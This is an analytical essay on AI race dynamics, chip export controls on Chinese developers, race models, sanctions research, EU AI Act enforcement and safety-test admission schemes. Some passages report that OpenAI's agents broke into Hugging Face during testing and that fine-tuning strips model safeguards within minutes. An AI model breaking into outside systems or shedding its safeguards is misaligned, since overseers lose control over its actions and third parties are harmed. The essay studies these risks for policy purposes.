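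The numbers for AI are largely guesswork, but the size of the delay relative to the lead is informative. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind the leaders, and the November chip rule might delay China as a whole by two or three months. An extra two months would lengthen a six-month lead by a third. In the model, the rule would then make the race safer only if it raised the Chinese side's enmity by less than a third.

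Nobody can measure enmity that precisely, but there are reasons to expect exclusion to raise it. Most directly, a loser that can buy the winner's products shares in the winner's success, but an export ban may leave it with nothing. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by sharing technologies and merging teams into joint projects, and exclusion does roughly the opposite.

The stakes of the race also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high even between countries that don't especially hate each other, if the winner's new technology would threaten the loser's security. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar game, in which the loser's payoff falls as the winner's advantage grows. A government that denies a rival chips on the grounds that AI will decide the balance of power also tells that rival how much it stands to lose. *Superintelligence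 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

Perceptions can make this worse, because a measure that one side regards as sensible insurance may look like aggression to the other, as *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues. For example, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing AI development an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, mentions a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. He concedes that the study concerned the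 public rather than the leaders who make such decisions. The newspaper editorial also isn't good evidence about how DeepSeek's engineers treat safety.

Supporters of exclusion can reasonably reply that enmity may already be close to its maximum. If it is 0.9, it can rise by at most 11%, to 1, so any ban that lengthens the lead by more than 11% makes the race safer. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to the rival's victory.) Someone who believes that China and the United States already see AI as a fight for survival should therefore worry less about provoking China than someone who thinks the relationship could still get much worse.

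In the model, the lead is the gap between the top two teams. If those are OpenAI and Anthropic, slowing DeepSeek doesn't change the gap, and the two American companies have as much reason to cut corners as before. The controls lengthen the lead only if the race is between countries, or if a Chinese developer is the leader's closest rival. Excluding the leader would be worse, since that would shrink the lead.

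A ban that drove a developer out of the race could reduce the risk more. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives an average chance of disaster of 83% with five teams and 67% with two, assuming that capabilities are public and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that enmity is at its maximum. The risk is lower with two teams because they are less likely to be close in capability. But Z.ai's history suggests that exclusion doesn't usually remove a well-funded competitor.

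A longer lead can also increase the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they learn how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the general pattern, a wider gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. Presumably a bitter rival that is far behind sees using unsafe technology as its best chance.

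### Whether rivals should know how close they are

Exclusion also tends to reduce what developers know about one another, because it cuts off customers, staff contacts and joint testing. In the 2013 model, though, more knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. Capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to a maximum, and the higher the maximum, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners.

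| What the teams know | Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | Maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead gains little on average by reducing safety precautions, since it might have won anyway. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take more risks.

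Learning about the rival as well can raise or lower the danger. Two teams that find out they are far apart can take more care, because the trailing team would have to take enormous risks to win. If they find out they are nearly level, both cut corners on safety. In the left column, the harm from discovering a close race outweighs the benefit of discovering a distant one, and in the right column the benefit outweighs the harm.

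Emery-Xu and colleagues traced much of this to an assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They replaced it with a probability that depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. If the teams' scores are k₁ and k₂, team 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and not enmity. A team that is 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 86% of the time if m is 6. With very large m the formula reproduces the 2013 model.

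Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead counts for more, because a team can then greatly improve its odds of winning by giving up a little safety. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether secrecy helps. For one set of assumptions (enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44), public knowledge of the teams' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. This is because public knowledge mostly stops weak teams from racing blindly when luck plays a large part, but lets two close rivals see that every shortcut counts when the slightest lead decides the winner.

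Accurate information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up, as two Cold War examples suggest. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles in a hurry, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and knew that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. In the space race, the launch of Sputnik revealed real Soviet progress, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months.

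These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they hardly test the model. They were chosen to fit its categories, and Khrushchev's boast involved false information rather than secrecy. A closer analogue in AI would be an American company that speeds up because it wrongly believes a Chinese laboratory is hiding a much stronger model. Exclusion from markets makes that mistake easier to make and harder to correct.

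It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Anthropic's chief executive believes that AI systems are beginning to speed up the development of their successors "across the industry" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If so, a small lead could grow by itself, which would make the race more decisive and strengthen the case for secrecy in this model. But that case depends on each side choosing its level of safety once, with no chance to respond to the other.

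### What changes when rivals can respond

Real developers release one model after another and watch what their competitors do. *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) model development as a repeated race in which careless teams move faster than careful ones. In the 2020 paper, teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and a careless team risks being found out and earning nothing that round.

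Suppose a careless team is 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival. It gets 60% of the market if nobody finds out, but loses all its customers if it is exposed. If it had been careful too, it would get half the market. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and any final prize, carelessness is the better strategy only if the chance of exposure is below one in six. The 2013 model has no comparable penalty. A sales ban weakens the penalty for the excluded developer, because customers it has already lost can't leave in response.

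Fudenberg and Koh (2026) go further in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by letting firms slow down or pause at any time. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Whenever the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

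The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how much the risk of disaster reduces the value of racing:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't sustain pacing (staying level with safety research) in the kind of equilibrium the authors mainly study, where firms respond only to current conditions.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.
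- Between the two values, both are possible, and expectations decide which one happens.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two values are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. In units of their initial profit flow, two level firms would each earn 0.40 by pacing together and 0.34 by racing together, so both prefer pacing. But a leader whose rival will race regardless earns 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down alone would reduce its earnings by about 1.5%, which is enough to make it race.

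In this model, a firm with a lead is cautious only if it expects its rival to hold back after catching up. A firm can create that expectation by pacing as long as its rival does and racing if the rival stops. The threat to race works only if the firm can see what its rival is doing. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms keep new models hidden before release, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. In the middle range, pacing may collapse altogether if the delay is too long.

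Secrecy is harmful in the repeated race, though it helps in a highly decisive one-off race. The repeated race seems closer to the present situation, with new models every few months and no agreed finish line, so the loss of visibility should probably count against exclusion. Fudenberg and Koh wrote their model for profit-maximising firms, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China.

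Rivalry has a different effect if a disaster is equally likely however far firms get ahead of safety research. Stronger rivalry (a larger β) then lowers the hazard at which firms can begin to pace together, because they gain less from racing side by side. This makes mutual restraint possible in more cases, although firms may still race. It mildly supports the view that critics exaggerate the danger of enmity.

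Even in this model, safety research advances by itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing slows safety research by leaving researchers less time with systems at each level of capability, and by drawing people and computing power into making systems more capable. If so, a leader's pause could also make other developers' systems safer, because they can use published safety research too.

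The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu also leave out agreements. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the trailing side gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides do better by keeping it. A broad ban on technology exports would leave the leader with less to offer.

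### Whether a leader spends its lead on caution

Even if exclusion lengthens the lead, it reduces the risk under (e) only if the leader uses the extra time to be careful. Amodei has supported both exclusion and caution. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he argued in January 2026 against giving China's AI industry "a giant boost" during the next several years, because he expected the critical period of AI development to fall in those years. In September he proposed that developers slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up.

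Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each developer with access much like an employee's, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democracies would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He says that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make systems behave as intended. But he wants the United States to keep its lead. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he thinks the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

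The lead limits how much time a leader can lose before a rival catches up. CAISI estimates the lead at six months. Even if the chip rule adds two or three months, the total falls short of the year or two that Amodei wants. The leader may be able to slow down for longer if followers rely on distillation, because they can't copy models it hasn't built yet. Blocking distillation reduces that reliance, and a follower that has learned to do without the leader's outputs is more likely to keep advancing when the leader slows down.

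Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, is the clearest written link between a developer's lead over competitors and its caution. Anthropic had earlier committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

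Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The policy doesn't promise a delay if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic argues that if careful developers delayed in that case, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

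This is close to what the 2013 model predicts, since the company is more careful when its lead is longer. But excluding Chinese developers might not make Anthropic slow down, for two reasons. The condition covers every competitor, so a longer lead over DeepSeek doesn't trigger it if OpenAI is only weeks behind. Anthropic also needs clear evidence about its rivals, which it admits it will often lack. A ban could slow Chinese developers but also make them harder to observe, leaving Anthropic less sure that it is ahead.

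The policy is evidence of Anthropic's intentions, which the company can revise. Someone who pushed for the change notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic always had the power to do so. Anthropic's July 2026 version still included the appendix on competitors. The appendix does not quantify a significant lead, so the company has to judge for itself when it has one.

President Trump's remarks after his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping are evidence against the idea that being ahead encourages caution. He said that the United States was ahead by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people said two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A lead of that length would roughly cover the time Amodei wants. But Trump also said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He treats the lead as something to keep, whereas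 Amodei is willing to give up part of it. Trump doesn't decide how much testing OpenAI or Anthropic does, but some of the coordination that Amodei proposes is legally difficult for the companies without his government's help.

The Manhattan Project also gives a reason for doubt. Fear of a German atomic bomb justified taking risks during the Second World War, but Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. People organised to work fast may not slow down when their original reason for hurrying disappears.

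A leading developer may also have selfish reasons to call for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. A slowdown for everyone could protect its position. The proposal may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a good reason to want outside evaluators. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If China sped up its own AI development in response, the United States would have less time for safety work than its lead suggests.

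Some restraint has come from developers matching a rival's commitment rather than from one of them having a lead. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admit embedded evaluators, and Alberto reports that Sam Altman soon said OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too. The two companies are close rivals, and the 2013 model predicts the most corner-cutting between close rivals. This is only modest evidence, because admitting evaluators delays a developer much less than pausing does, but it fits the repeated models better than the 2013 one. Neither company had to exclude the other for this to happen.

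## Market access as a reason to adopt safety measures

A government can also admit a developer to its market only if the developer adopts certain safety measures. This works through effect (b), how careful the developer is. In this case, the government threatens exclusion but would rather not impose it.

Whether the threat works depends on four quantities:

- V is what the market is worth to the developer.
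- C is what the safety measures would cost it, including any delay to its products.
- q₁ is the developer's chance of access if it complies.
- q₀ is its chance of access if it doesn't.

Complying is worth V × q₁ − C on average, and refusing is worth V × q₀. The developer therefore gains by complying only if

V(q₁ − q₀) > C.

The table works this out for a market worth 100 and measures that cost 50.

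| Policy | q₁ | q₀ | V(q₁ − q₀) | Does complying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban by nationality | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Unconditionally open market | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Conditional access that the developer believes in | 0.8 | 0.2 | 60 | Yes |
| Conditional access that the developer doubts | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | No |
| Conditional access with few checks | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20 | No |

A government that permanently bans developers by nationality can't use access to its market, however valuable, to get them to adopt safety measures. DeepSeek, for example, would stay banned even if it improved its safeguards, because it would still be a Chinese company. A government with an open market has no leverage either, because developers already have the access it could offer.

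To have leverage, the government must also convince the developer that complying will secure market access. A Chinese company might reasonably doubt an American promise of access, because a new Congress or another trade dispute could close the market after the company had paid for the measures. In the fourth row, that doubt makes complying a bad deal, even though the government is still quite likely to turn away a developer that refuses.

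Several small markets can together justify a safety measure that none of them would justify alone. A country whose market is worth 20 offers a gain of only 12 at the probabilities in the third row, well below the measure's cost of 50. If five such countries demand the same measure, the developer pays the 50 once and gains 60, but it may have to pay for five measures if each country demands a different one.

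A developer can also lower C by complying only in the markets that require it. Limiting privacy protections to those markets does no harm to anyone elsewhere, but a filter on biological questions that covers only Korean users does almost nothing to stop an attacker in another country. Conditional access reduces catastrophic risk most when the required measure changes the model itself or how the company tests it, because those changes apply everywhere.

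Open-weight developers are harder to influence through sales. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models without paying the companies that made them, so the American market may be worth much less to Alibaba than the number of its American users suggests. Chips are worth far more to Chinese developers, but the United States hasn't asked for safety measures in exchange for them. In EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Drezner cites the American-led chip controls on China as an example of sanctions with no real demand attached.

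Supporters could answer that the controls are meant to slow China down. If a government offers chips in return for safeguards and the developer agrees, the government has to hand over the chips and give up the delay. The better choice depends on whether a few months' delay or the safeguards would reduce the risk more.

### What sanctions research says about threats

Political scientists have studied how governments respond to the same kind of pressure. In early research, 34% of economic sanctions from 1900 to 1990 were classed as successes in one widely used dataset, and a critic who reassessed the same cases accepted only 5%. But the dataset consisted almost entirely of sanctions that governments had actually imposed.

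Counting only imposed sanctions leaves out many of the cases most likely to succeed. If a government expects to give in eventually, it does better to give in before sanctions begin. Suppose a large country threatens 100 others and 60 yield at once. It imposes sanctions on the remaining 40, and 10 of those yield later. Someone who studies only the imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 25%, although the policy worked 70 times out of 100. This is a selection effect, because the country imposes sanctions only where the threat has already failed. Lacy and Niou likewise found, using a game-theoretic model, that sanctions are most likely to be imposed when they are least likely to work.

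*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) looked for this effect in 195 cases from American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, where official procedures leave a public record of threats. It counted a case as a success only if the other country made a significant change and carried it out.

| Subject of the dispute | Successes when the US only threatened | Successes when the US imposed sanctions |
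|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The difference is statistically significant across all cases, but not for the trade cases alone. When cases are counted from the first threat, 46% succeeded without sanctions, another 13% succeeded after the United States imposed them, and 41% failed.

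Governments still have reason to impose sanctions as well as threaten them. The stubborn targets would have resisted anyway, and other targets yield because they believe the threat is real. In many of the environmental cases, the target changed its behaviour within days of the sanctions, once it saw that the United States wasn't bluffing. T. Clifton Morgan, another sanctions researcher, told The New York Times (2022) that enforcing sanctions can make later threats more credible even when the sanctions themselves fail.

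A larger dataset shows a smaller advantage for threats. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, of which 845 led to sanctions and 567 ended as threats. The success rate is 27% if the target must give in at least partly and cases with unknown or unfinished outcomes count as failures. It is 56% if negotiated settlements also count as successes and those cases are left out.

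With settlements included, the dataset contains 262 successes at the threat stage (46% of the cases that ended there) and 314 after sanctions began (37% of the cases in which they were imposed). The gap is 9 percentage points, compared with Drezner's 25. Threats still seem to succeed somewhat more often, but most of the successes came after sanctions had started. More recently, Weber and Schneider (2022) examined 326 sanctions that the EU, the United Nations and the United States threatened or imposed between 1989 and 2015, and found no increase in their overall success.

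Some of the factors associated with successful sanctions correspond to terms in the leverage condition. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, found that sanctions succeeded more often when they would severely hurt the target, which is roughly a high V, and when an international institution took part. In Morgan and colleagues' data, sanctions imposed by several countries together succeeded 51% of the time under a strict definition of success, compared with 31% for sanctions imposed by a single country.

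These studies concern pressure on governments, and an AI developer could be easier or harder to influence. A company cares more about profit than about sovereignty, so it may accept a demand that a government would find humiliating. But its home government may not let it comply. In Drezner's theory, two countries that expect more conflict each fear that a concession now will weaken them in the next dispute, which leads to deadlock if the demand can't be met in part. This fits the United States and China much better than Italy and OpenAI. A demand for safeguards is more promising if it can be met in part, for example by opening a model's hosted service to foreign testers but not its training code.

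### AI services that governments blocked

Several governments have blocked an AI service and asked its developer for changes. These cases are more relevant than trade disputes, but they are few and the demands were modest.

| Service and country | Main demand | Main change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Explain how it uses personal data, give people rights over the data, protect minors | New privacy information and an opt-out form | About 4 weeks |
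| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | A legal basis for sending data abroad, deletion of prompts already sent, a privacy policy in Korean | A revised policy in Korean and partial acceptance of the other demands | About 10 weeks |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Protect Italians' personal data | Later commitments to a different regulator about inaccurate answers | About 11 months to those commitments |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Stop it producing sexualised images of real people | Tighter limits on editing such images | About 2 weeks |
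| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | The same | The same limits and a written promise of further steps | About 3 weeks |

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. On 11 April it set out its conditions and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet them. It would lift the order "only in that case", according to a press release quoted by Security Affairs (2023). OpenAI therefore knew what it had to do and had good reason to think that doing it would restore access, which means a high q₁ and a low q₀ in the leverage condition. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI applied the changes across Europe, not only in Italy.

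South Korea offered DeepSeek a similar bargain on gentler terms. DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads in mid-February 2025, but existing users could keep using the app and anyone could still use the service on a computer, according to PBS News' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*. The company told the regulator that it considered the Korean market important. The regulator published its findings on 24 April. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) lists the regulator's demands and notes that DeepSeek had by then added age checks and fixed several security flaws.

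An official said DeepSeek could decide to resume downloads once it had carried out the recommendations. The company resumed downloads four days later, having accepted the recommendations only in part, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The government still had some leverage after that. DeepSeek had to report on its progress within 60 days, and the regulator planned at least two checks, Asia Business Daily reported.

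DeepSeek was much less cooperative in Italy. It told the data regulator that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator opened an investigation and barred the company from processing Italians' data, as Fortune (2025) reported. DeepSeek may have cooperated more in Korea because it valued that market more, or because it had learned from Italy by then. Its later commitments to the Italian competition authority suggest that its first refusal was not a fixed policy.

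Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, within a day of each other in January 2026, after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. Other governments were also pressing the company, so it is hard to say how much the two blocks alone achieved. Both markets were small enough for xAI to ignore if they had been alone.

None of these five cases changed a practice that has much bearing on catastrophic risk. The Grok cases come closest in kind, because the demand concerned what the system would help people do, and a developer could use similar filters against dangerous biology or hacking requests. But filters on image editing say nothing about how xAI tests a model before release or what its agents do on its own servers. (The American directive against Anthropic, which ended after the company agreed to stronger cybersecurity safeguards, did concern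 dangerous misuse.)

The demands in these cases were also easy to meet. OpenAI had to write explanations and build some forms, which took about four weeks. If a government instead demanded that a developer delay every major model for three months of testing, C would be many times higher. The good record of blocks over privacy therefore doesn't show that a block over catastrophic risk would work as well.

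### The EU's power to restrict a model

The European Union can use market access to get developers to adopt safety measures against catastrophic risk, and it doesn't shut out any nationality in advance. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties, including by restricting a model's sale or having it withdrawn. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

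The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The largest Chinese training runs had used about twice that by October 2026, so the leading Chinese models should be covered along with the American ones. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The EU's code of practice for these duties covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

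The Commission would normally take several steps before restricting a model. It can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, with access through an API or to the source code. If the evaluation gives it serious grounds for concern, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk. Before making that request, it can hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any resulting promises legally binding. Article 93 of the Act also lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

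A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, whose revenue was $105 million in 2025, the limit would be €15 million, or about a sixth of that revenue. The Commission has been enforcing the rules for only a few months, which is too short a time to show how readily it will use these powers. Its first decisions will probably have a strong influence on developers' estimates of q₀, and other developers will notice if it lets a careless one stay on the market for years while it exchanges letters.

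The Act has a large advantage over Italy's block on ChatGPT because a single decision covers 27 countries. It also sets the same duties for OpenAI and DeepSeek. On paper, it meets the leverage condition fairly well because V is large, compliance keeps the market open, and refusal can close it.

The condition above omits the developer's option to stay out of the European market, which earns nothing and costs nothing. Suppose the market is worth 100, compliance would cost 90, q₁ is 0.8 and q₀ is 0.2. Complying is then worth −10 (0.8 × 100 − 90). If the developer expects to pay 30 in fines for defying the rules, defiance is also worth −10 (0.2 × 100 − 30). The developer does best by staying out, and heavier fines would make defiance even worse by comparison.

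A milder form of this happened in 2024, when Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. Its complaint was mainly about data protection law, and it still offered Europeans a text-only model. A developer that stays out of the EU has much the same effect on catastrophic risk as one that the EU bans, and it has no new reason to be careful.

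The Act also deals poorly with modifications made after a developer publishes a model's weights. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that someone who modifies a model takes on the provider's duties only if the modification is significant, which under the Commission's guidelines depends largely on how much computing power it used. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little, so the most dangerous change can fall below the threshold while a harmless one that uses more computing power exceeds it.

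### Admission by safety test

The United States has no comparable law, and the dispute over Kimi K3 in July 2026 was mostly about whether to restrict models because they are Chinese. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing every sufficiently capable model, foreign or domestic, open or closed, for three dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and escape from human control. Only models that passed could go on sale, and regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a problem.

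Under this plan, a Chinese developer would gain a route into the market that doesn't depend on its nationality, which raises q₁. American developers would lose their automatic access, which lowers q₀ for them. The second change may matter more for catastrophic risk, because the most capable models are American and their makers earn a great deal at home.

The article leaves open who would do the testing. It mentions an industry body, suggested by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and a bill that would have CAISI run a network of approved auditors. The article's ideal is an international agency whose results every government would accept.

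*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a more demanding version, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Before starting a very large training run, a developer would need permission and would have to describe the model, its expected abilities and its security measures. During training, the regulator would set specific requirements, and the developer would propose an experiment to show that each one is met. The regulator would check the results before allowing any sale, and would attach conditions that apply afterwards.

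Early oversight matters because a test before sale can come too late to prevent loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before anyone could have submitted the model for approval. But an American regulator can't monitor a training run in China unless the Chinese government agrees. It could apply the full aircraft scheme to OpenAI but only the final test to DeepSeek. Oversight during development, the part of the scheme that deals best with loss of control, is therefore the hardest to extend to a foreign developer.

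### How far a test can be trusted

A test can miss the danger it is meant to find. *Certified Safe* counts reliable experiments among its plan's main unsolved problems. Aircraft regulators know fairly well how wings fail, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a capable agent might misbehave. Just Security notes that OpenAI and Anthropic discovered their models' break-ins only days or weeks afterwards, and both had far better access to the models than a government tester would have.

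The article's claim that passing a review would reduce the risk to "a manageable level" is too optimistic, as is its use of the government's assessment of Kimi K3 as evidence that such reviews are feasible. That assessment used a selection of tests and covered only cyber capability, so it shows that a government can measure one danger quickly, but not that it can certify a model as safe against all three.

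A poor test also weakens the incentive to adopt safety measures. Suppose again that the market is worth 100 and the measures cost 50, and that a safe model passes 90% of the time. If an unsafe model passes 20% of the time, the measures raise the developer's expected revenue by 70, which is more than they cost. If an unsafe model passes 60% of the time, they raise it by only 30, and the developer does better to skip them. Allowing retries has a similar effect, because an unsafe model with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

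An imperfect test may still be worth using if the alternative is no test. A test that stops 40% of unsafe models stops more than an open market does. The test would do harm mainly if customers or officials took a pass as proof of safety and dropped other precautions.

Open-weight models pose a separate problem for testing, because nobody can recall the weights if a later test finds a flaw. Users may also remove the safeguards after testing. Gomes cites a UK AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can do this within minutes. He adds that researchers did much the same to an older closed OpenAI model through its API for under $0.20, so the weakness affects any model that customers can retrain.

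A valid test of an open-weight model would have to remove the safeguards first and measure what the model can still do. A model that could then give serious help with a biological weapon would fail, even if the original version refused to. Its developer could train it without the dangerous knowledge, or offer it only as a hosted service with filters. Either might be expensive for a company whose strategy depends on giving away a capable general-purpose model, so the cost of compliance (C) could be much higher for Moonshot than the cost of hiring a few more safety researchers.

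Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards unmonitored channels. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that their staff used banned public AI tools. This is decent evidence that people get around bans, although office workers who break company rules are not the users who cause the most concern. It supports admitting models that pass a test over a general ban, because a company that can choose from several cheap, approved models has less reason to break the rules. Gomes himself prefers controls built into the chips that run the models, though he admits these would be difficult to apply to older hardware.

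### Whether foreign developers would take the test

A Chinese developer might refuse American screening. According to Just Security, China already screens both foreign and domestic AI models before their public release to make sure they meet its content rules. Beijing could hardly object in principle to another country doing the same, but it may not want American officials to examine its most capable models before anyone else has seen them. China's draft export controls would also require a licence to install a large model on a foreign customer's servers, and giving unreleased weights to an American laboratory could well fall under the same rule.

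A developer that earns little from American users also loses little by refusing the test. Moonshot, for example, could publish its weights without taking it. The result would be about the same as a ban on that model, so the possibility of refusal is no reason to prefer a ban to a test. But it does suggest that admission to the American market won't be enough of a reward by itself. Access to chips or rented computing power might be enough, if Washington were willing to give up some of the delay that its controls produce.

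Protectionism could also undermine the plan. Officials could write a test that Chinese models fail for reasons unrelated to danger, or demand documents that no Chinese company may legally provide. American developers would have a commercial interest in encouraging such requirements. Just Security uses the phrase "smokescreen for protectionism" for the view that Chinese open-weight models are too risky but American ones are safe. If Chinese developers suspected that the requirements were protectionist, they would put q₁ close to zero and not bother to improve.

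Publishing the requirements in advance and applying them to American models first would make the promise more believable. Letting a developer appeal or use a laboratory in a third country would also help. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because developers can train their models to answer questions they have seen. A regulator could publish the pass mark and the kinds of task while keeping the tasks themselves private, as CAISI does with its unpublished benchmarks. But a company that fails would then have to trust the result without being able to check it.

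Insurers, auditors, investors and large buyers could act as gatekeepers alongside governments. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that these groups can reward careful developers. They describe how owners of commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters put on new roofs after their insurance premiums rose. Similarly, an insurer might charge a bank less if the bank's AI agents had passed an independent test of their resistance to hijacking. Such rewards are gradual, so they don't depend on a single decision to admit or refuse a developer. A foreign company may also trust an insurer's interest in profit more than a government's promise.

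However, insurance works best for losses to the customer who buys it. A bank's policy might cover money stolen through a hijacked agent, but it wouldn't cover a pandemic that a stranger started with the same model. The bank's insurer therefore has little reason to check how well the model refuses dangerous biological questions.

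## The two exclusions of Anthropic by the US government in 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models because their safeguards might have a flaw. Other developers may have drawn opposite lessons from the two cases, since the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on use and the Commerce Department wanted stronger safeguards.

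### The dispute over weapons and surveillance

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which mostly favoured Anthropic. The company's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits by technical means or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had to trust the Pentagon to honour the contract.

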